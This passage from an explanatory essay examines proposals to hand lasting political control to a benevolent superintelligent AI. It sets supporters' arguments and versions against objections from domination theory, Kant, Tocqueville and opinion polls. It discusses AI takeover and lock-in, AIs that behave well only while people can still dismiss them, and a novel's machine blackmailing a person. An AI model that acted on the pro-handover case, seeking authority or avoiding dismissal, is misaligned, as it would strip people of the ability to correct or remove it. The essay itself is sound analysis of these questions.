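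Oman may be the closest existing parallel to comfortable dependence. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare it with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed extremely poor and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers believe they must do to stay in power. If that is right, the Omanis' comfort depended partly on their ability to threaten their ruler, and an automated army could remove that ability.

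### Who would own the machines?

In a response to the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people have much control to lose. "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" he asks. Mowshowitz, who quotes this response, agrees that nobody controls society as a whole. But he argues that human decisions have still shaped what happens, because everything has needed human cooperation and people could replace a system that failed them badly enough.

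Cowen also expects ownership of AI to be widespread and competing AI systems to keep one another in check. He sees no reason why AIs in China and America should conspire against people. Mowshowitz answers that they don't need to. If every person and company owns an obedient superintelligence, the owners who keep making their own decisions will lose to those who let the machine act alone, so ownership will matter less and less. Rivalry among the machines would not protect people from this, just as rivalry among humans has not protected monkeys.

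Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when the economy is changing fast. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But aristocrats mainly owned land, while modern investors can own a small share of every company, including new ones, so they would not have to guess which industry will win. Many aristocrats also remained comfortable for generations, so the example is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would become poor.

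Drago and Laine predict almost the opposite. They think people who own capital when AI replaces labour will keep their position permanently, and everyone else will be unable to catch up. They draw on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, to argue that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. If they are right, owning capital would protect some people very well, but most people would not own enough of it.

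Both views assume that somebody enforces property rights. A share certificate is useful only if a court will uphold it, so people who rely on ownership still rely on the state. Any one person is much weaker than the rest of society combined, but she ordinarily keeps her house because her neighbours want the same law to protect theirs. Automated companies might also want reliable property law, but it is much less certain that they would want it to cover people who contribute nothing to them.

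### Could an AI speak for people?

If people can no longer follow what companies and governments are doing, each of them might have an AI that can. It could read the law, compare candidates and bargain for its owner. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their possible remedies, but they argue that society as a whole can drift away from what people want even while every AI does what its user asks. However well a delegate argues, the other side can still refuse if the client has nothing to offer and no way to cause trouble.

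Delegates would be more useful if they helped people act together. Weak individuals have usually gained power by organising, and an AI that could negotiate with millions of others in an afternoon would make that much easier. Mowshowitz also hopes that an aligned superintelligence could work out how to prevent disempowerment. He thinks this is a much better plan than asking an AI to solve alignment, because in this case the AI would already be trustworthy. He mainly worries that people will take irreversible steps before they ask.

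That worry depends on how much time people have to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. It examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. The assumption matters because people would still have leverage for much of the process. If AI stalled halfway, or if strikes and lost elections made companies slow down, people could use the leverage from the work they still did to secure better rules.

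### Votes without leverage

Perhaps the best objection is that democracies do not give people votes in exchange for being useful, and that governments often treat pensioners generously. Even Mowshowitz, who agrees with the paper's conclusion, doubts that taxation has much to do with representation. He mentions Mitt Romney's remarks, as a US presidential candidate, about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote against him. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence comes mainly from their ability to strike, rebel or stop turning up to work.

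Institutions still serve pensioners, whose work they no longer need, but pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, there would be no economically useful group to support everyone else. Even so, people who lost their jobs would keep their legal right to vote, and a majority could vote early on to tax AI companies and limit what they own. Norway's voters did something similar with oil.

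Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while citizens, and even politicians, have less and less effect on what the state does. They also point out that people have always had to carry out the result of a vote. Clerks count the ballots, officials implement the new policy, and if a defeated president refuses to leave, soldiers decide whether to obey him. When machines do all these jobs, an election will change the government only if the machines follow the result, even when the people who control them have lost.

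## The case for handing control to a benevolent AI

Obedient machines could help a defeated government stay in power. To prevent this, supporters of handover would give lasting authority to an AI that cares about everyone, so that no politician or chief executive could turn it against other people.

The current debate centres on "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo calls the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley.

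### Government as a service

Alexander treats the state as a provider of services such as policing, courts, roads and defence. People rarely object when a machine takes over a service and does it better. Few mind, for example, that a machine sorts their post. If making good rules and enforcing them fairly are also services, then machines may govern too.

The case for handing over control is more persuasive given how little power most people have now. A voter in a large country has one vote among millions, and officials she will never meet decide how long her mother waits for an operation. If an AI made that decision faster and without favouritism, the voter would give up very little power and her mother might live. Mills attributes a stronger version of this argument to Amodei and others. In her account, they hold that if AI had proved better than people at averting disasters, it would be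 unreasonable and perhaps wrong to keep control from it. Amodei rejects her account of his views.

However, customers usually decide what to order, and they can change suppliers. If the state is a service provider, citizens are its customers, so the comparison is a better argument for an AI they can dismiss than for one they can't. In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) asked Claude what an AI ruler would need, and the first requirement it listed was knowing every relevant fact, including what people want. Elections supply some of that knowledge, and an AI might find a better way to get it. But elections also let people remove a ruler who knows what they want and ignores it.

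More capability does not guarantee better government. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) argues that if agencies adopt AI while their incentives stay the same, they may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. A supporter of handover could answer that this is a reason to put a benevolent AI in charge, since it would have no budget or career to protect. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will ever make administration independent of people in this way (*AI as Social Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

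### Five versions

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The political ideas behind these names differ widely in how much they leave people to decide, so the town council that wanted to reopen its old road over the hill would fare differently under each.

"Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. For decades after his death, the Turkish army regarded itself as the guardian of his secular state. It mostly let elected politicians govern, but overthrew them in 1960 and 1980 when it judged that they had endangered the state. An AI with this reserve power would let people hold elections, pass laws and open whatever roads they liked, and would step in only to defend certain principles. The AI would decide when those principles were under threat, as the generals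 did in Turkey. After the 1960 coup, the military regime hanged the prime minister it had deposed.

President Claude would put an AI into an existing office. If the AI faced the same limits from a legislature, courts and voters as human presidents do, people could still vote it out, and the legislature they elected could reverse its decisions, such as closing a road. This would probably be the easiest version to try and then abandon, at least while some people still knew how to do the job.

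In a Parliament of Angels, AIs would presumably make the laws. The name recalls James Madison's remark in 1788 that if angels governed people, government would need no controls. How much people decided would depend on how the AIs got their seats. If each district instructed its own AI, people would still choose the aims and leave the bargaining to machines, so the councillors' AI might trade its vote on another issue to get them the road. If the AIs held their seats by right, people could only petition them. Several AIs could also check one another, although AIs trained in similar ways might all make the same mistake.

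In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" is a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI in this role would prevent wars and rebellions, including rebellions against itself, and leave taxes, schools, religion and roads to people, even if they managed them badly. Although its role would be limited, an AI strong enough to stop every army could also take over everything else, so people would have to trust it almost as much as they would have to trust a god.

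In the God version, people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and he suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". After that one decision, people would have only the choices the AI left them. It might leave them many if it thought self-government was good for them. The council might get its road back, but only for as long as the AI agreed. Teslo believes, but is not certain, that Alexander favours this version. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to it even if the AI is as benevolent as Alexander supposes.

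### Rule by a few, or war

Supporters can argue that a good and lasting human government will not be available, so they do not have to show that an AI would govern better than one. *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that companies will build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. It says that a race to do so would probably end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Even if the companies managed to align their AIs, a tiny group of people, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and some of the options the AIs offered them would amount to taking over the world.

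Unlike some human rulers, a benevolent AI would at least have no relatives to enrich and no fear of prison after leaving office. It might also prevent a war. If two countries each believed that superintelligence would give the other a decisive advantage, each would have a reason to attack before the other finished building it. Neither could rely on the other's promise to stop, but an AI that both helped build and inspect could enforce an agreement between them.

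This argument has a gap, because somebody has to hand over the power. A person with sole control of a superintelligence who wanted to rule would keep that control, and one who was willing to give it to an AI could give it to an elected government instead. If the same few people wrote the AI's values, they would still be ruling through it. The argument therefore works best while many parties have enough power to insist on a say in what the AI values.

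*AI 2040* describes a way to get into that position. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence in which they threaten one another's computing power. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and the handover happens the same year. By then governments have had eleven years to study increasingly capable systems in the open, whereas the winner of a race would have had only months to study them in secret.

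Teslo considers this the most concrete account of handover so far. In the post that launched the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". The AI developer whom Teslo quotes is also unenthusiastic about rule by a machine, but he fears it much less than the possibility that "we might all die". People who compare handover only with tyranny, war and extinction leave out the option of not building superintelligence, which Mowshowitz regards as the only plan less bad than handover.

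### What life might be like

The best-known picture of a good life under machine rule comes from the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, whose series about a civilisation called the Culture began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its spaceships and enormous artificial worlds. People there live for centuries without money or compulsory work. They can change sex and produce drugs in their own glands, and they are free to leave the Culture.

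Unlike Williamson's humanoids, Banks's Minds let people take risks. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people go rafting on lava, some without a backup of their minds. The Culture's members also vote on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, and many who oppose the war break away.

The books also contain good arguments against the Culture. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Idirans because he can't accept a society that machines run. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine blackmails a champion board game player into travelling to a cruel empire to compete in the contest that decides who rules it. He learns only afterwards that the Culture was using him to bring the empire down. Banks plainly prefers the Culture to the empire, but even his machines don't always ask people's permission. The novels can make a benevolent machine government easier to imagine,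 but they are not evidence that anyone could build one, since the Minds are benevolent only because Banks wrote them that way.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether life would still have a point if technology had solved every practical problem and the world were well governed. He does not argue for handing control to AI. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. It is the smaller difficulty, because people could still spend their time on sport, shopping or raising children. In deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical purpose too. A pill keeps people as fit as exercise would, a machine predicts better than they can which sofa they will like, and a robot may be better at looking after the baby.

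Bostrom finds several things that would still be worth having. People could feel great pleasure, including pleasure in things that deserve it, such as beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use a club to get the ball into the hole. Some purposes also depend on who carries them out. If a man has promised his dying father to tend a grave himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him. None of these requires people to govern, so Bostrom's book supports the claim that life under a benevolent AI could be good. It gives less support to the claim that people should accept a government they can't remove.

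Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because it would be much smarter than people. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts so that people would be safe with it, though he admitted that he did not know how.

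Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a longtime friend of Hinton's, disagreed at the same conference. She thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which she thought nobody should have to give up. Hinton was mainly asking how people could survive beside something stronger than they are, and Li was concerned with the standing they would have if they survived. His comparison to a mother and baby supports her concern, because a baby can get its mother out of bed by crying but does not choose where the family lives. Mothers also expect their children to grow up, whereas Hinton's AI would have to go on caring for people who never caught up with it.

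### What people would have to trust

The case for handover depends on people being able to verify that the AI is benevolent, and a trial seems the obvious way to do that. Suppose a thousand towns each let a copy of the AI govern them for twenty years, and no copy ever abuses its power. If these 20,000 town-years were independent trials, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would give 95% confidence that the chance of abuse is below 0.015% per town per year, which few human mayors could match.

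But the trials would not be independent. If the copies behaved well because each knew that people could still dismiss it, all thousand might change on the day that dismissal became impossible. The trials would show only how the AI governs under supervision, which a handover would end. Inspecting the AI's internal workings would help more than trials in another thousand towns, if people could do it well enough to tell a benevolent system from one that was behaving well only until it could no longer be dismissed. A superintelligence would also face choices that nobody had imagined during the trials, and people who approved of everything it had done so far might still not know what it would choose.

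A benevolent AI would have to stay benevolent. If its values had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong each year, the probability that they were still sound would be about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. Human governments go wrong far more often, but people can often replace them, and tyrants eventually die. An AI with permanent control would have to be reliable enough never to need replacing.

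Supporters can reasonably reply that the usual problem with a good king is a bad heir, and an AI need not have a successor. It could also keep many copies of its values and compare them for errors. However, the same stability would make it harder to correct values that were mistaken from the start. An AI that had preserved the best European opinion of 1700 would now be enforcing some appalling laws. The result would be lock-in, a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. If the AI instead changed its values as people changed theirs, it would have to tell whether they had learned something or it had persuaded them.

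The last requirement is a legitimate mandate. Teslo can't see at what point most of humanity would consent, and *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that nobody has voted even for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that people wouldn't vote for it if asked. A worldwide referendum might answer this objection for the people who voted, but not for their grandchildren. Constitutions also bind later generations, but they can usually be amended. An AI that put its own rule to a vote every ten years would have a much better claim to govern. However, a superintelligence could probably win any campaign it entered, so people would need to be sure that it was not deciding how they voted.

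These requirements are easier to meet if people can still dismiss the AI in practice. They could then tolerate some doubt about its values, correct it if it changed, and renew or withdraw its mandate. People could keep this power over President Claude but not over God. The more permanent the handover, the more certain people would need to be before agreeing to it.

### Who supports it

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is higher still inside the AI companies. The estimate is rough, and Teslo, a writer, had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before making it. Williams describes the view as extremely unpopular with the general public but mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has considerable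 influence at Anthropic.

Not everyone who expects a handover wants one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls handover the "silent consensus" and told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people don't always think it is good. Supporters of a handover also differ from the smaller number of people who would accept human extinction if something better followed. Musk came close to that position when he described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer).

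Mills's report of 25 November 2026 made this a dispute about Anthropic. Her sources said that some employees there expect people to give superintelligent systems authority over humans, think this can be safe, and often favour it. She also reported that an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it had full corporate approval. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

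In his denial, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, including a late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. Mills's account makes that remark less alarming, since Amodei was talking about AI taking the professor's place in a research group. In February 2026, Amodei said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he has also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse.

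A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" comes closer to supporting handover. It suggests that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, although he offers this as one possible economy and says the AIs' judgement could derive from human values. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Judging by the remarks that Mills and Castro report, Mowshowitz has the better case about Amodei himself. Other leaders' statements are better evidence about the company than about him.

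Others in the industry also say they oppose the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected Ball's "silent consensus". Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of using talk of human control to position themselves commercially and politically while building the same kind of products as everyone else. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations have done well by bringing the machine future closer and end up "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal.

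## The case for human self-rule even under a perfect machine

Many people oppose handover because they doubt that the AI would be as good as its supporters hope. Suppose, though, that it makes no mistakes, never changes its values and treats everyone fairly. If the state is a provider of services, as Alexander thinks, its customers have nothing to complain about. Some philosophers argue, starting from the case of slavery, that these people would still have lost their freedom.

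### The kindly master

On one common definition, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, a person is free if nobody stops her doing what she wants. A slave would meet this definition if his master were so fond of him that he never gave him an order. Few people would call that slave free, even if he got up when he liked, chose his own work and kept his wages.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit draws on a Roman tradition in which a free person has no master, kind or cruel. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) still describes the slave as completely lacking this freedom, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

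Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the power to interfere arbitrarily with the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the party interfering can do so at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. As *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) points out, Pettit therefore doesn't object to all interference. A tax office takes people's money, as a robber does, but taxpayers can appeal against the bill, argue publicly for a lower rate and help vote out the government that set it.

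Pettit also suggests a rough way to recognise domination, the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye, even if some are rich and others poor, because none of them has to fear or flatter the rest. A slave can't, because he depends on his master staying kind and has to flatter him.

### From the master to the machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers took control, people would survive at their sufferance. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's definition to argue that people should not want that kind of luck. With its steps set out in full, the argument is:

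1. A person is unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if that power goes unused.
2. A superintelligence with permanent authority could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could not stop it.
3. Its benevolence would make harmful interference unlikely, but would give people no control over it.
4. People living under it would therefore be unfree, however well it treated them.
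5. People should not give up their freedom in this way, even in return for excellent government.
6. They should therefore refuse the handover.

Supporters of handover can hardly deny step 2, since they want an AI strong enough to stop wars and depose tyrants. They might deny step 3 if engineers could build an AI incapable of wanting to harm people, but Sparrow doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Pettit would object even to an AI that understood people's interests perfectly, because he thinks anyone who overrides your view of your own interests dominates you, however good their intentions.

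A defender of handover would do better to reject step 5. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, does so by imagining a far future in which a friendly AI has made people rich and decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might rival them. If the AI can never act against their interests, they go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can overrule them, it stops them. Luck thinks people should prefer the AI that stops them. He thinks they should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something can still interfere when that is right.

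The story does show that some harms are too great to accept for the sake of freedom. But it supports giving an AI much less than control of everything. An AI with the powers of a night watchman could prevent the massacre without setting taxes or deciding which roads stay open. Human societies also prevent crime without giving anyone unchecked power, because courts can review what the police do.

Luck's other argument is that if people should reject anything that could interfere with them at will, they should also hope that God does not exist, since God would be more powerful than an AI and equally impossible to remove. Some people accept this conclusion, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. Believers may answer that God is perfectly good, but supporters of handover imagine a good machine too. Anyone who would welcome God and refuse the machine therefore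 needs to explain the difference. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would deserve such power. He also quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state Pettit recommends.

### Guardians who never leave

Luck supports his view with the example of the family. Most people think parents should have some power over their children that the children can't check, because nobody could bring up a child without it. But children grow up, and people have long argued against treating adults the same way.

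In "What is Enlightenment?" (1784), Immanuel Kant criticised adults who choose to remain under guardians. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and called it self-imposed when people have enough intelligence to think for themselves but lack the courage. Kant thought this condition very comfortable, because a person who can pay need not think. He can rely on a book instead of his own understanding, a pastor instead of his own conscience and a doctor to decide his diet. The woman in the warm flat, whose bed tests her blood and whose breakfast suits the result, gets similar guidance without having to pay.

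Kant's essay is less useful against a perfect machine than it first appears. If the machine judges better than anyone else, people who follow its advice may be sensible rather than cowardly. Kant also did not think that enlightened people had to govern themselves. He praised Frederick the Great of Prussia as a ruler who could tell his subjects to argue as much as they liked about anything, but to obey. A machine that allowed complete freedom of speech but ignored every vote would meet this standard. However, Kant also wrote that no generation may bind the next to doctrines it cannot correct, which counts against any handover of power that later generations could not reverse. In a 1793 essay, he said that the greatest despotism imaginable is a government that treats its subjects as children for their own good.

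Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled through the United States, thought democracies might end up with such a government. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a power standing over the citizens that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would meet their needs, manage their most important affairs and help them enjoy themselves. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep people in "perpetual childhood". It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but it would leave people fewer and fewer occasions to use their own will, until they lost the habit.

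Elections would not necessarily help. Tocqueville expected citizens to leave their dependence just long enough to choose their master, then return to it, and he doubted that people who no longer managed their own affairs could choose well. This is a problem for any plan to let an AI rule subject to a regular vote. His prediction seems most likely to come true in generous welfare states, but so far it has not. Denmark has one of the world's most generous, and more than 80% of its voters still turn out at general elections. But Danes also staff and run that state themselves, so they get plenty of practice at managing their own affairs.

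### Whose will would the machine carry out?

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean for the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. If the machine always did what people wanted, its supporters could say that people still ruled through it. But a machine that already knew what everyone wanted would learn nothing from an election, and if it could ignore the result, the election would decide nothing. Teslo admits that asking for more than survival can seem self-indulgent, like a child complaining about desserts during a famine. But she warns that even futures people imagine as good may preserve much less of what they love about being human than they expect.

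Zhou denies that there is a single will for the machine to carry out. Some AI researchers have hoped that an AI could act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Zhou thinks nobody has such a volition and that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that struggle for control. He thinks their conflict is often productive and that no settlement could let all of them win.

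The town council can illustrate this for a group. Suppose it has three members and three plans for the old road over the hill.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Reopen it to cars | Make it a cycle path | Leave it shut |
| Ben | Make it a cycle path | Leave it shut | Reopen it to cars |
| Clara | Leave it shut | Reopen it to cars | Make it a cycle path |

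Three councillors are deciding what to do with a closed road. Anna and Clara prefer reopening it to cars over making it a cycle path, Anna and Ben prefer a cycle path over keeping it shut, and Ben and Clara prefer keeping it shut over reopening it to cars. Whichever option the machine chooses, a majority would prefer another, even if the machine understands all three councillors perfectly. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

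Human councils face the same problem and resolve it by bargaining or by the order in which they vote, so the paradox doesn't show that a machine would choose worse than people do. Zhou objects that the machine's choice would be permanent. He writes that "a permanent peace means permanent losers", who would be right to reject their disempowerment, whereas Clara can try again after the next election. His argument is much stronger against an AI that settles humanity's direction than against one that runs the hospitals, because almost everyone already agrees that cancer should be cured. Zhou declares, "I do not consent". He also hopes that a machine given power over humanity might hand it back. A benevolent AI might well do so if it agreed with Pettit.

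Zhou also worries that machines are making people more alike. He recently attended a talk where Claude had obviously written every slide, and he notices the same voice in videos and in his email. If machines influence what people think and want, people's satisfaction with machine rule is weaker evidence in its favour.

### Contented dependents

The hardest objection to the case for self-rule is probably that it seems arrogant to tell the woman in the warm flat that she is wrong about her own life. She is not suffering, and she might say that she doesn't want to run anything.

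In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gives a reason to be wary of such contentment. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wishes have adjusted, without his noticing, to what he can get. He argues that satisfied wishes are poor evidence for an arrangement if the arrangement itself produced the wishes. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch. By contrast, a woman who has learned from living in both a village and a city that she prefers the city won't change her mind just because a house in the village comes up for sale.

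One could test the dependents' contentment by giving them real authority over something, such as the region's roads, and asking them again after ten years whether they want self-rule. But if they had already lost the necessary skills, they might do badly and gladly give the roads back, even though their great-grandparents had valued running them. People also sensibly accept many limits, and nobody distrusts a man's contentment because he has stopped wishing he could fly. Supporters of handover can even use Elster's argument against self-rule. People have never had a ruler they could safely trust, so they may have come to prize self-rule because nothing better was available.

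Robert Nozick tried to show that people care about more than contentment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an experience machine. A person floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to his brain, would believe he was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person. Comfortable dependence would take much less from people than the tank, since the woman's son and her garden are real. Her situation is closer to Nozick's "result machine", which would bring about in the real world any result its user could have produced. He found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

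In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine that they were living in an experience machine by mistake and could either stay or return to their real lives. 87% chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 46% when told nothing about their real lives, and half when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared above all about living in reality, nearly all of these students should have left. De Brigard suggested that status quo bias, a preference for what one already has, explains much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine.

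Status quo bias may also explain some of the horror at machine rule. Suppose historians discovered that a hidden machine had governed a country well since 1950, while its ministers believed they were in charge. Many citizens who would never have voted to install the machine might hesitate to switch it off. But the bias also makes the dependents' contentment weaker evidence that machine rule is good, because they would tend to approve of whatever system they grew up in. And habit can't fully explain why people value reality, since 54% of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to return to them.

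### Can a machine be a master?

A flood can ruin a farmer, but it doesn't dominate him, because it has no will. If a machine has no will either, the people who live under it have no master, whether they fare well or badly. Sparrow thinks it is unclear whether an AI that is incapable of wanting certain things would count as an agent at all. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A superintelligence that makes plans and refuses requests would probably count as an agent too.

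Even if the machine itself did not count as a master, people might still have masters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination does not require a literal slave owner: tyrants dominate their subjects, and men dominate women in patriarchal societies. The company that built the machine could be in a similar position. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, even without superintelligence. If the builders were long dead, people would be living under rules that nobody could amend. Pettit might not call that domination, but it would be lock-in, and Kant's objection to binding later generations would apply.

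A more general problem with Pettit's definition is that if the mere capacity to overpower someone counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, and a machine would make little difference. Any hundred of a woman's neighbours could overpower her if they agreed to, and she would have no remedy if the police joined in. Pettit's defenders can answer that the neighbours, unlike a superintelligence, have no common will until they organise, which is difficult and which other people may resist.

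The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misidentified the wrong. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that what people rightly resent is being placed beneath other people. Pettit's 2026 paper replies to him. If Kolodny is right, a machine that ruled everyone alike might be easier to accept than a king, because it would not make anyone another person's inferior. This would help the case for handover, provided no small group controlled the machine.

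### What self-rule costs

Another reply is that most people have never governed anything, so they have little self-rule to lose, and many of them would agree. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. When asked what stopped them from having a say in community decisions, 48.7% chose the answer that their view would not change anything. The organisation recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35, so the results do not represent any country's population.

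Pettit's kind of freedom requires those who govern to answer to everyone else, so people can have it without governing. A voter who has never won an argument at a public meeting still benefits when a minister resigns for fear of the next election. People under a dictator lack even this accountability, and a benevolent machine might be a great improvement for them. But they can still hope to replace the dictator one day, and a permanent handover to a machine would end everyone's hope of replacing their rulers.

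An objection that is harder to answer is that welfare matters more than autonomy. If a machine could save a child's life, her parents would probably not ask who had appointed it. But much of the benefit would not require giving the machine permanent authority. A cancer drug works equally well if voters can dismiss the AI that designed it. Giving up the right to dismiss the AI would only spare voters the harm of dismissing it unwisely.

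Keeping the right to dismiss a perfect machine could lead to many deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that government by the machine saves ten million lives a year, and that voters who could dismiss it would mistakenly do without it for one decade in every century. Keeping that right would then mean a hundred million more deaths a century. Anyone who thinks self-rule is worth that many lives has to say so openly, and many people would not. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he would regard the prospect as a threat. The argument from domination shows that people would be giving up something important, but it can't show that they should never do so. With a real machine, voters could not be sure that dismissing it was a mistake.

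### What people say they want

Opinion polls indicate that a handover of control to AI would not currently have public consent in the United States, though they can't settle whether people ought to keep self-rule. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies regard as success. Of the respondents, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

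Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, weighted to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who has priority for a medical procedure.

Machine rule had much more support in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40. It asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions", and 41% said yes while 49% said no. But the question opened with a statement that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Support fell to 35% for letting an AI control the world's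 largest militaries, even though the stated purpose was to reduce deaths from war.

These questions were not about a perfect machine, so people may have been objecting to the unreliable AI they know. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven to be more accurate than humans. 81% wanted both AI and a human, and 3% wanted AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust in AI, and respondents may not have believed that AI was more accurate.

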